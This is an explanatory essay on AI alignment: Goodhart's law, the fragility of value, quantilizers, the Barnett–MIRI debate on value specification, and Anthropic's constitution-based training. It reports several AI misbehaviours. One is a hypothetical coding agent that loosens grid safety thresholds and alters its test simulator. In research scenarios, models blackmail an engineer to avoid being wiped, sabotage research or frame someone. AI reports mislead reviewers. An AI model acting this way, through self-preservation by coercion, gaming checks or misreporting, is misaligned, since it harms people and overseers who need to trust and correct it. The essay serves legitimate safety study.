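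Goodhart's law describes the same pattern for measurements. A proxy stops tracking its target once somebody optimizes the proxy. Suppose a company hires whoever scores highest on a test. Applicants' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the test measures it almost exactly. But one applicant in 10,000 has seen the answers and scores 100.

If a hundred people apply, there is a 99% chance that none of them has seen the answers, and the top scorer's skill will be about 9.9. If a million people apply, about a hundred have seen the answers, and the company will hire one of those. Her expected skill is 5, the same as a random applicant's. The test is as accurate as before, but the company has now searched through enough applicants to find the rare ones whose scores are misleading.

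The general argument for fragility works the same way. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of possible futures than anyone has experienced. Some of these futures may score extremely well on the slightly wrong goal for reasons unrelated to what people value. If the optimizer picks one of them, its high score is no evidence that it is good, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless. Carlsmith considers this argument imprecise and not airtight, because it leaves open when and why a future's score stops correlating with its value.

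### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the claim for goals that omit something. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot pursues a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. They proved that the robot will eventually make the person as badly off as you like, whichever attributes the goal mentions and whatever route the robot takes, if two conditions hold:

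- If you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- Some attribute that the goal omits can fall low enough.

To state the first condition exactly, let $s$ list the amounts of all the attributes, let $U(s)$ be the person's utility, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that there are enough resources for $s$. The condition is that for every utility level $u$, the set

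$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Here this means that no attribute can run off towards plus or minus infinity while the state remains both possible and at least as good as $u$.

For example, suppose a robot spends a household's weekly budget of $100, and its goal is to buy as much food as possible. The household also needs medicine. Let $F$ and $M$ be the amounts the robot spends on food and medicine. We can compare two ways the household might value these amounts.

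| Food | Medicine | If one can replace the other: $F + M$ | If the household needs both: $\ln F + \ln M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | 100 | 6.8 |
| $50 | $50 | 100 | 7.8 |
| $90 | $10 | 100 | 6.8 |
| $99 | $1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| $99.99 | $0.01 | 100 | 0.0 |
| $99.9999 | $0.0001 | 100 | −4.6 |

In the last column, the robot helps at first, because the household was spending too little on food. Anyone who tested it only during this phase would approve of its goal. After that it does harm, without limit unless something stops medicine from running out. If the robot had to spend at least $1 on medicine, the total could never fall below 4.6. If food could replace medicine dollar for dollar, leaving medicine out would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical assumptions, the first condition holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to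 the resources it uses. This is true of most things people want.

They also describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers can give the system only two of these four as goals. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually makes things worse than they were before it started.

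The theorem covers goals that ignore something completely, but other errors can do much less harm. Suppose the robot's goal includes both food and medicine but gives food 60% of the weight instead of 50%. It maximizes $0.6\ln F + 0.4\ln M$, so it spends $60 on food and $40 on medicine. The household's total is 7.78 instead of 7.82, about the same loss as if its budget had shrunk by $2. So a future run by an AI that slightly overvalues art could be very good, even if a future run by an AI that ignores consciousness would be worthless.

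Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to have the robot leave unchanged every attribute that its goal doesn't mention. Any gain as measured by the robot's goal is then a real gain, but the robot needs to know what to leave alone, which may be as hard as listing what people value. The other is to keep changing the goal. At each step, the person names the attributes where extra resources would currently help her most. In the household, she would ask for food until the robot was spending $50 on it, and then stop. This works if the robot changes things slowly compared with how often she checks, and if it never wastes anything. A wasteful robot might throw out all the medicine for one extra crumb of food, in which case her best option is to switch it off immediately.

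### When Goodhart's law does no harm

Many goals mention everything that matters but measure it imperfectly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure $M$ that equals the real value $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

They asked what happens to $G$ as someone selects options with higher and higher $M$. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Extreme values are vanishingly rare under a normal distribution and much more common under a power law, which describes things like the sizes of cities.

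| Real value | Error | As selection on the measure gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Real value keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Real value rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Real value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure stays an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The measure eventually becomes a harmful guide |

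The company's test resembles the third row, because skill has an upper limit and a few errors are enormous. In the first row, the best-scoring option is usually worse than it looks, but it is still better than lower-scoring options.

A high correlation between the measure and the real value therefore doesn't show that selecting hard is safe. If the correlation is 0.99 and the errors have thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to go no further than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if everything is normally distributed, their formula allows selecting roughly the best option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

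These results assume that the error doesn't depend on the real value. If the applicants who steal the answers are mostly the weakest, strict selection does worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the expected real value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, large errors occur with low real values, so maximizing the measure maximizes the error.

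El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that asks its user what she wants next, although what she has already seen affects her answers. They generated 100,000 versions of the system and scored each one with a measure that underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal. The version ranked first by the measure scored 986 on the real goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard this toy case as strong evidence about real systems.

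Nobody knows what the tails look like for the goals of real AI systems. Error also has more than one source. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy its training objective, and that the objective is at best a proxy for what developers want.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must provide to make a goal safe. They consider fixed goals that depend only on outcomes. For example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then alters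 the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that took random actions would probably never get a change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, if a very capable agent is to reach an acceptable level of performance $V$, its goal must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(V \,\|\, v)$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here $v$ is slightly more than the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary goal, and $D$ measures how far $V$ is from $v$. The number $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When $p$ is small, the designer can't tell beforehand which good outcomes will be possible, so she has to supply a long list of alternatives.

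If $V$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A developer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the list might have to include billions of outcomes. By their formula, the requirement would be that large only if acceptable outcomes were astronomically rare.

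The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second version sorts outcomes into known groups, with every outcome in a group equally good, but still assumes that how good one group is reveals nothing about the others. People don't learn values that way, since someone who knows that a town's residents dread fires can guess how they feel about floods. The amount of information required to specify a safe goal therefore depends heavily on how well the machine generalizes.

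### Faces with nostrils

The AI researcher Katja Grace made a similar point in 2019, when she questioned whether value is complex and fragile enough to make alignment so hard. The usual examples involve a person who writes down a list of values and forgets boredom or consciousness. Someone describing a human face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a neural network that learns from photographs doesn't leave them out. What it learns may be slightly off, yet most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values would similarly be closer to ours than a written list would be.

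One reply is that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers adjust an image with no constraint except to activate a network's neurons as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. An AI that optimized its learned values would look for the highest-scoring future, which could be as far from what people value as that noise is from a recognizable image.

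Another reply is that people are nearly perfect judges of faces but much worse judges of futures. A network trained on people's ratings of futures may learn which ones look good to people rather than which ones are good. More ratings from the same people won't correct a mistake they all make, whereas more photographs can correct a network that draws faces badly.

The most upvoted reply questioned what "slightly wrong" means. Two goals that seem close to a person can be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and vice versa. We need a measure of the distance between values before we can decide whether a small error matters.

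With one such measure, we can prove that value isn't fragile. Suppose the machine's goal $\hat{u}$ gives every possible outcome a score within $\varepsilon$ of its true value $u$. Let $o^*$ be the best outcome and $\hat{o}$ the one the machine picks. The machine picks the outcome with the highest score, so $\hat{u}(\hat{o}) \ge \hat{u}(o^*)$, and therefore

$$u(\hat{o}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{o}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{u}(o^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(o^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

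The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful the machine is. But this bound requires the goal to be nearly right about every outcome, including ones nobody has imagined. The company's test was nearly right about 9,999 applicants in 10,000, and that wasn't enough. Developers can check a goal only on a sample of cases, so they can learn that it is nearly right about most outcomes, but not that it is nearly right about all of them.

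A later review of this exchange argued that people on both sides had treated fragility as a fact about values, when it is a measure of how sensitive the outcome is to errors in the goal. The loss from an error depends on the kind of error and on what happens next. A machine that pursues a flawed goal without limit may produce a very different future from one that pursues the same goal mildly.

Grace also challenged the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Many corporations and individuals already have aims that don't match everybody else's, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy similarly works only if the robot is slow compared with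 the person who supervises it. But correction offers no protection if an AI improves itself in three hours, as the one in Yudkowsky's short story does.

### How slight is slight?

Carlsmith suspects that the paperclip example makes the fragility of value look more plausible than it is, because wanting only paperclips is nothing like a slight error. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Over a wide range of situations, such an AI might behave much like the one its developers wanted. It is far from clear how hard it would have to optimize before its behavior diverged from what they wanted.

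Paperclip maximizers also never have enough, since twice as much steel means twice as many paperclips. Other values can be satisfied with few resources. Suppose an AI could get 99% of what it wants from one small planet and would need whole galaxies for the last 1%. People could give it almost everything it wants while giving up little themselves, so it would have much less reason to fight them. But it might still take over to get the last 1% if doing so were easy and safe.

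The argument applies to anyone with slightly different values, so we can also test it on humans. Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures include endless repetition of one wonderful experience, and Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept that. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky should see these friends as paperclip maximizers. Two utilitarians who disagree slightly about which pleasure is best might see each other that way too. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you should trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even yourself next year, because your values may have changed slightly by then.

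Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with complete control over the future. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. A commenter on his essay adds that ordinary population growth fills the world with agents whose values differ from ours. Yet few of us think we would be better off with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

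But a balance of power isn't enough by itself. If a paperclip maximizer has to share the universe with a staple maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer, the result is hardly better for people. At least one of the powerful agents has to care about people, or people need enough power of their own to bargain.

### The almost-right future

Yudkowsky now regards his best-known example, the future that has everything except novelty, as unrealistic. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that engineers who could give a superintelligence every human value but one could almost certainly also stop it from acting until they had added the last one. They use the example only to show that a mind can share most of our desires and still produce a catastrophe.

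Their main worry is that developers won't get nearly that close. An AI might develop something a bit like curiosity and something a bit like a wish to conserve nature, and observers might call it partly aligned. It could then pursue its strange curiosity without being conscious, and preserve humans in an edited form it preferred. People who care about wildlife might similarly edit parasites that cause agony, if they could.

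Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could fail to give humanity a good future even if it had a weak preference for free people getting what they want. An AI with billions of different preferences might have this one, and even a billionth of the universe would be enough for a very good human future. But the AI could interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They also expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one.

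With the household's budget, a robot that gives medicine 1% of the weight still buys $1 worth, which is much better than none. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with partly human values would be more like a robot that spends that dollar on something that only resembles medicine.

They accept that a goal could in principle refer to whatever people are trying to do, without listing every desire, but they don't believe that present training methods could reliably give an AI such a goal. Their pessimism depends less on fragility than the 2009 essay's did, because developers who have almost no control over an AI's goals will fail even if a wide range of goals would be acceptable. Fragility matters more to someone who thinks developers can get the goal nearly right, because it determines whether the remaining error would ruin the outcome.

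### Must a capable machine maximize?

Most of these arguments assume a machine that picks whichever future scores highest. People who expect advanced AI to behave like this often appeal to coherence arguments. An agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes do worse than it could by its own standards. The stamp collector who pays to swap stamps in a circle is one example, but an agent can lose out even when nobody is exploiting it. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million for each life it saves in one ward and turns down chances to save lives for $100,000 each in another. Moving $1 million from the first ward to the second would lose one life and save ten. Proponents conclude that a capable AI would notice such waste and remove it, until it behaved like an agent that maximizes expected utility.

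This shows less than it seems to, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a robot that turns in circles all day is coherent, and it has no goal that it could pursue to an extreme. Thornley's rule for the emigrant and her visas also shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking all its options. Carlsmith doesn't think coherence arguments justify much confidence that nearly all sophisticated agents will become maximizers.

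A defender can answer that nobody will pay for a robot that turns in circles. Developers want AI that produces results, including results they don't know how to produce. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Rewarding results may well produce agents with goals about results, and such agents have a reason to remove waste. This argument is better, but it depends on what developers choose to reward, and they could choose differently.

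### The top one percent

A modest goal isn't enough to make a machine stop, because even one whose goal is to make only ten paperclips may keep checking its count forever. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed changing how the machine chooses its actions instead of limiting its goal. Her "quantilizer" starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by how well they achieve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, for example the top 1%.

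This limits the harm it can do. At worst, every harmful action is in the top 1%, and the quantilizer then chooses each of them 100 times as often as an ordinary person would. In general, for any harm that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm from the quantilizer}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm from ordinary actions}].$$

If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million, the top 1% of them do so at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster would be or how the goal is wrong.

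Suppose the outcome pump applied this rule to the fire, ranking the possible futures by the mother's distance from the burning building and picking at random from the top 1%.

| | Without the pump | Top 1% at random | With distance maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays inside | 90% | 0% | almost 0 |
| Firefighters carry her out | 10% | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| Explosion throws her out | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.999% |

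The goal is just as bad as before, since it still ranks the explosion first. But explosions are so rare that they make up only a ten-thousandth of the top 1%.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can provide, some goal pursued with a limited amount of optimization does better than acting without any information. Their agent weighs its goal against a penalty for departing from default behaviour. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its earlier version during further training.

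The bound for quantilizers is weaker when a machine makes many choices. If it chooses 100 times a day with a one-in-10,000 risk each time, we should expect a disaster about every 100 days. The risk can also grow when a disaster takes several steps. If it needs two unusual actions in a row, each with an ordinary probability of one in a thousand, the disaster's ordinary probability is one in a million. When the machine picks from the top 1% at each step, each action's probability can rise to one in ten and the disaster's to one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as likely. To keep the original bound, the machine has to rank whole plans instead of single steps.

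The ordinary actions must also be safe to begin with. An action that is harmless when one person does it can be dangerous when a million copies of a machine do it at once. The bound limits only harm, so the top 1% of actions may still be worse than the top 10% if the errors in the goal have thick tails.

Someone who wants a cure for cancer may also find the top 1% disappointing, because a hundred ordinary research plans are unlikely to include one that works. She could have the machine pick from the top millionth instead, but if ordinary plans cause a disaster one time in a million, the bound no longer rules out the possibility that every plan the machine picks causes one.

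## Does the difficulty remain once machines understand what people mean?

Someone who wants a cure for cancer can now ask a language model for ideas in plain English without adding that the patients should survive. The outcome pump, by contrast, accepted only measurements, such as a woman's distance from a building. Since machines now interpret ordinary requests roughly as people mean them, it is fair to ask whether we can still learn anything about AI from the old cases.

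The best-known exchange on this question began in October 2023, when the researcher Matthew Barnett published an argument about OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied, as did Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the exchange was about what MIRI had said years earlier, but the participants also disagreed about how much it helps if a machine understands human values.

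### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument was about value specification, which he took to mean finding an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as a person would. A developer could then, at least in principle, connect that function to a machine that maximizes whatever function it is given. Barnett rejected the popular version of the argument, in which Yudkowsky thought machines would never understand human values and GPT-4 proved him wrong. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people.

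An AI that merely understands human values doesn't supply such a function, since it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 did more because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. It usually answered moral questions reasonably and did what people intended instead of what they literally said. He judged that it came close to an average person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text, and he expected later models to provide an adequate function, by which he meant one about as good as a human.

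He distinguished obtaining the function from getting a powerful AI to pursue the outcomes that the function scores highly. He argued that MIRI had described both tasks as hard, so it should have become somewhat more optimistic if the first had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Part of Barnett's evidence was a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron. He also cited a paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

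One could object that a function that judges only as well as an average person isn't good enough. Barnett replied that, according to Yudkowsky's essay about the pump, a safe wish must include all the judgements the wisher would make. An ordinary person's brain contains those judgements, so an ordinary person's standard should be enough. He concluded that the complexity of value shows only that machines have to learn values, because programmers can't write them out. That rules out very naive approaches but is little evidence of how hard alignment is today.

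### Replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict something as simple as which answers a person would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting the right content into its preferences. Soares's paper had made the same point with contraception. People can learn that natural selection favoured sex because it produces children, and still feel no urge to give up contraceptives.

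Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky had described an AI that maximizes smiles. It asks its programmers whether it may inject people with heroin, and they say no and add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then considers making people's brains release their own opiates. By now it understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it behaves reassuringly. This AI speaks English and can predict what its programmers will think, so its failure can't come from misunderstanding them. According to Bensinger, the example is about goals that work well when a machine pursues them weakly and fail when it pursues them hard. He read the cauldron case the same way, as showing how hard it is to define even a small task so that maximizing it does no serious damage.

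He also asked what problem GPT-4 was supposed to solve, since developers could already make a machine consult a human. Another participant compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, which is also short but which nobody thinks solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could have all the information the system has and check each step.

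This answers part of the objection, but a fast and well-informed judge may still be easy to fool. Suppose a judge recognizes 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. If a well-meaning colleague occasionally proposes something harmful, the judge will almost always catch it. But if a machine generates 1,000 harmful plans in search of one that gets through, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

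As with the company's hiring test, we can infer little from the judge's good record in ordinary cases about how it would do against a persistent search.

Soares therefore doubted that even ordinary people could name a concept that is safe for a superintelligence to optimize. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by referring to what people would want, as coherent extrapolated volition does. If indirect reference is allowed, he didn't think learning values was very hard, though getting the reference right would still take work. But he would rather refer to careful people than to GPT-4's model of people, because small flaws in how the model represents people's reasoning could grow into large differences in what the modeled people end up endorsing.

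He suggested a partial test, which is to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with something like extrapolated volition on its own. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass. The test measures originality in philosophy, and few people would pass it either, so a failure wouldn't tell us much about whether a model meets Barnett's more modest standard.

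One member of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science. Yudkowsky considered the spread of language models a small reason for hope, since they might let developers put readable sentences at the centre of a machine's thinking. He thought the success of deep learning in general was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can read what a neural network has learned.

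### The 2024 note

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay about the pump, saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the pump isn't an AI, and that he would have used one if he had wanted to show what AI can't do. The essay is about how much information human values contain. That matters for a larger argument because it affects how much information a developer has to get into a machine's goals.

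Barnett replied that he was criticizing the larger argument, not the parable itself. In that argument, people had long used the parable to show that humans can't specify what they want precisely enough. He argued that a good scoring function would help with this problem, because developers would only have to get an AI to care about the output of that one function, which they could connect directly to the AI. They would no longer have to get it to care about something as complicated as human values.

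Yudkowsky argued that no one can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world, for instance as a person who presses a button when things go well. A capable machine that experiments with the button will find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also gets it pressed. Barnett thought people could prevent this, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and supervisors can use simpler AI tools, with no goals of their own, to help them check.

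Some later experience supports each of them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that an AI asked to review work critically gives a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases. But an AI's report sometimes convinces a reviewer that the AI achieved something it didn't, occasionally even when the reviewer has been told to look for that kind of cheating. AIs that choose their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to milder reviews. Judging may generally be easier than inventing, but it gets harder when the inventor also writes the report.

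### Which disagreements were about words

Bensinger explained that MIRI had adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for whatever would remain of alignment once developers could make an AI reliably maximize something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the world. He admitted that the term was confusingly vague. By his definition, a scoring function solves little until an AI pursues what the function scores highly, whereas Barnett counted the function itself as the solution and treated getting an AI to pursue it as a separate problem. Barnett granted that GPT-4 had not solved this second problem, so the disagreement over the term was only verbal. How hard the second problem is was a factual question, on which Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed. Barnett expected a good scoring function to make it easier, while Yudkowsky thought it would still be too hard, because nobody has a way to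 make an AI pursue a chosen goal.

"Human values" was also ambiguous. It can mean what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 reports quite well, or what they would endorse after long reflection, with new ideas and arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Another participant thought that Barnett and most of the commenters meant the first and MIRI meant the second. Working out the second would take original thought, which he judged far beyond GPT-4.

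Barnett accepted the distinction but denied that it settled the matter. Yudkowsky himself had recommended building AI for limited tasks before attempting a machine that pursues humanity's reflective values. A system meant only to cure cancer needs to know that patients should live and that kidnapping test subjects is wrong, but it doesn't need a finished moral philosophy. MIRI's writings had described even this more limited specification as difficult, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was clear progress on it. He seems right, since the pump's owner badly needed a machine that would ask what an ambiguous request meant and then carry it out without obvious harm.

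The two sides can also both be right about complexity. Let $V$ be a person's judgements about outcomes and $M$ a trained language model. Write $K(V)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces those judgements, and $K(V \mid M)$ for the length of the shortest one that can use the model. Then

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Yudkowsky's thesis is that $K(V)$ is large. Barnett's is roughly that $K(V \mid M)$ is small, because the model is huge and already contains most of what a description of human values would need. A few sentences may then be enough to refer to something very complicated.

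But a short description doesn't put a goal into a machine. Suppose it takes $n$ bits to single out the right goal, given everything the model knows, and developers can control $k$ of them. If training settles the rest at random, the chance of getting the right goal is

$$2^{-(n-k)}.$$

If $n$ is 20 and developers control nothing, the chance is about one in a million, so even a simple goal would be very unlikely. One participant in the exchange used a similar calculation to argue that the pessimistic case depends on developers' lack of control, and that the complexity of value adds little to it. Once developers have some control, a shorter description helps. If they control 15 bits, reducing $n$ from 40 to 20 improves the odds from about one in 33 million to one in 32. Training isn't really a lottery, but the calculation shows why Barnett's point matters more to people who think training gives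 developers some control.

### Understanding values and holding them

It is hard to tell whether a machine only predicts what people value or also values it. One critic of MIRI's position asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, but that doesn't explain why it gives one answer a higher probability than another.

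Another participant suggested a more practical standard. He was willing to say that current models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but he thought the old worry was whether powerful AI systems would care about them robustly. To do that, a system would need to have no competing goals, still behave well in new situations, and keep behaving well as it became much better at getting results. Researchers have since studied behaviour in new situations the most, because they can train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another.

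In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thinks that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, and that of a median human would be a close call, and that he would probably choose the model. This comparison concerns values after reflection, the sense MIRI insisted on, but nobody can run the extrapolation to check it. Hubinger is still very worried about future systems.

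### A goal in ordinary language

Anthropic has come closest to putting Barnett's idea into practice. Its early method gave a model a list of short principles, such as choosing the most harmless and ethical answer, and trained the model on its own judgements based on these principles. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, of roughly 22,000 words, for its model Claude. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that he works at Anthropic and helped write it.

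The constitution gives reasons for many of its standards. A list of rules covers only the cases someone foresaw, as in the pump example. A model that also understands why a rule exists can use the reason as a guide when the rule doesn't fit. For example, a model that knows only that it must not reveal a patient's records might refuse to give them to the ambulance crew treating him, but if it knows the rule is there to protect the patient, it can see that this is an exception.

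The document can be short compared with human morality because it relies on what the model has already learned. A model that has read millions of arguments about ethics can connect the word "ethical" to all of them. If the model's concepts are right and training makes it act on them, developers have something like the wish that Yudkowsky considered safe, to do what the speaker should wish for.

The text can still fail in two ways. If two of its principles conflict and it doesn't settle which matters more, the model has to decide. The wording may also permit something its writers would have rejected. In one online discussion, a writer drew on evolutionary biology to propose adding to such a constitution that an AI should regard itself as part of humanity's equipment for survival. A commenter suggested that the AI might sterilize everyone, make them immortal, and mass-produce children whose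 preferences were easier to satisfy. The writer replied that the draft plainly ruled this out.

When the commenter asked Claude, it agreed that the draft excluded this plan but described a gentler route to a similar result. Parents choose embryos with an AI's advice, each for good reasons. After three or four generations, people are less aggressive and easier for AI systems to cooperate with, and nobody has been forced or deceived. The writer thought this might be acceptable, though he remained worried about AI systems that change human values. A literal genie would have chosen the first plan, which a machine that interprets the document sensibly avoids. But people disagree about the second plan, so interpreting the document better doesn't settle whether a machine should avoid it too.

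### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on such a document, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from company emails that a manager named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

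These models understood the situation. In a typical response, the agent acknowledged that using the affair might count as blackmail, called the situation an ethical grey area, and went ahead because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal. Unlike the pump, this agent had a concept of blackmail and overrode it, which is much closer to what MIRI said it had been worried about.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in similar dilemmas. They then generated new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and compared the results. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

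| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI refuses in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI refuses and reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples the AI isn't in any danger and only gives thoughtful advice to a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Yet this training worked as well as the largest set of refusals, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions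 was 19%.

Training on refusals improved the models' scores on similar dilemmas but not on separate audits of their behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the refusal examples, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those examples. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have missed this misbehaviour and thought the problem was solved.

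In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and they often described a character's reasons and feelings. Training on a large and carefully built collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

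Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original models had learned how to behave in ordinary chats but not as agents with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the models drew on what they had learned from internet text, including a lot of science fiction, and continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the danger came partly from a model's skill at imitating people's stories about AI, which no thought experiment about a literal genie would have predicted.

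Some of the results bear on the difference between understanding values and holding them. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, so they hadn't merely memorized the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Even Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can evidently know what Claude is supposed to think without fully answering as Claude.

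Blackmail at 19% is still very common. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They had also switched off the model's private reasoning, so the explanations in their data are the ones it gives to users. A model could learn to give admirable explanations that don't drive its behaviour. The drop in harmful actions is better evidence than the explanations, but it doesn't rule this out.

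### How far good behaviour carries over

Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the refusal experiments, where a change that looked large in one setting did little elsewhere. Lindsey's view is also compatible with the success of the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training examples and highlighted those that generalized best.

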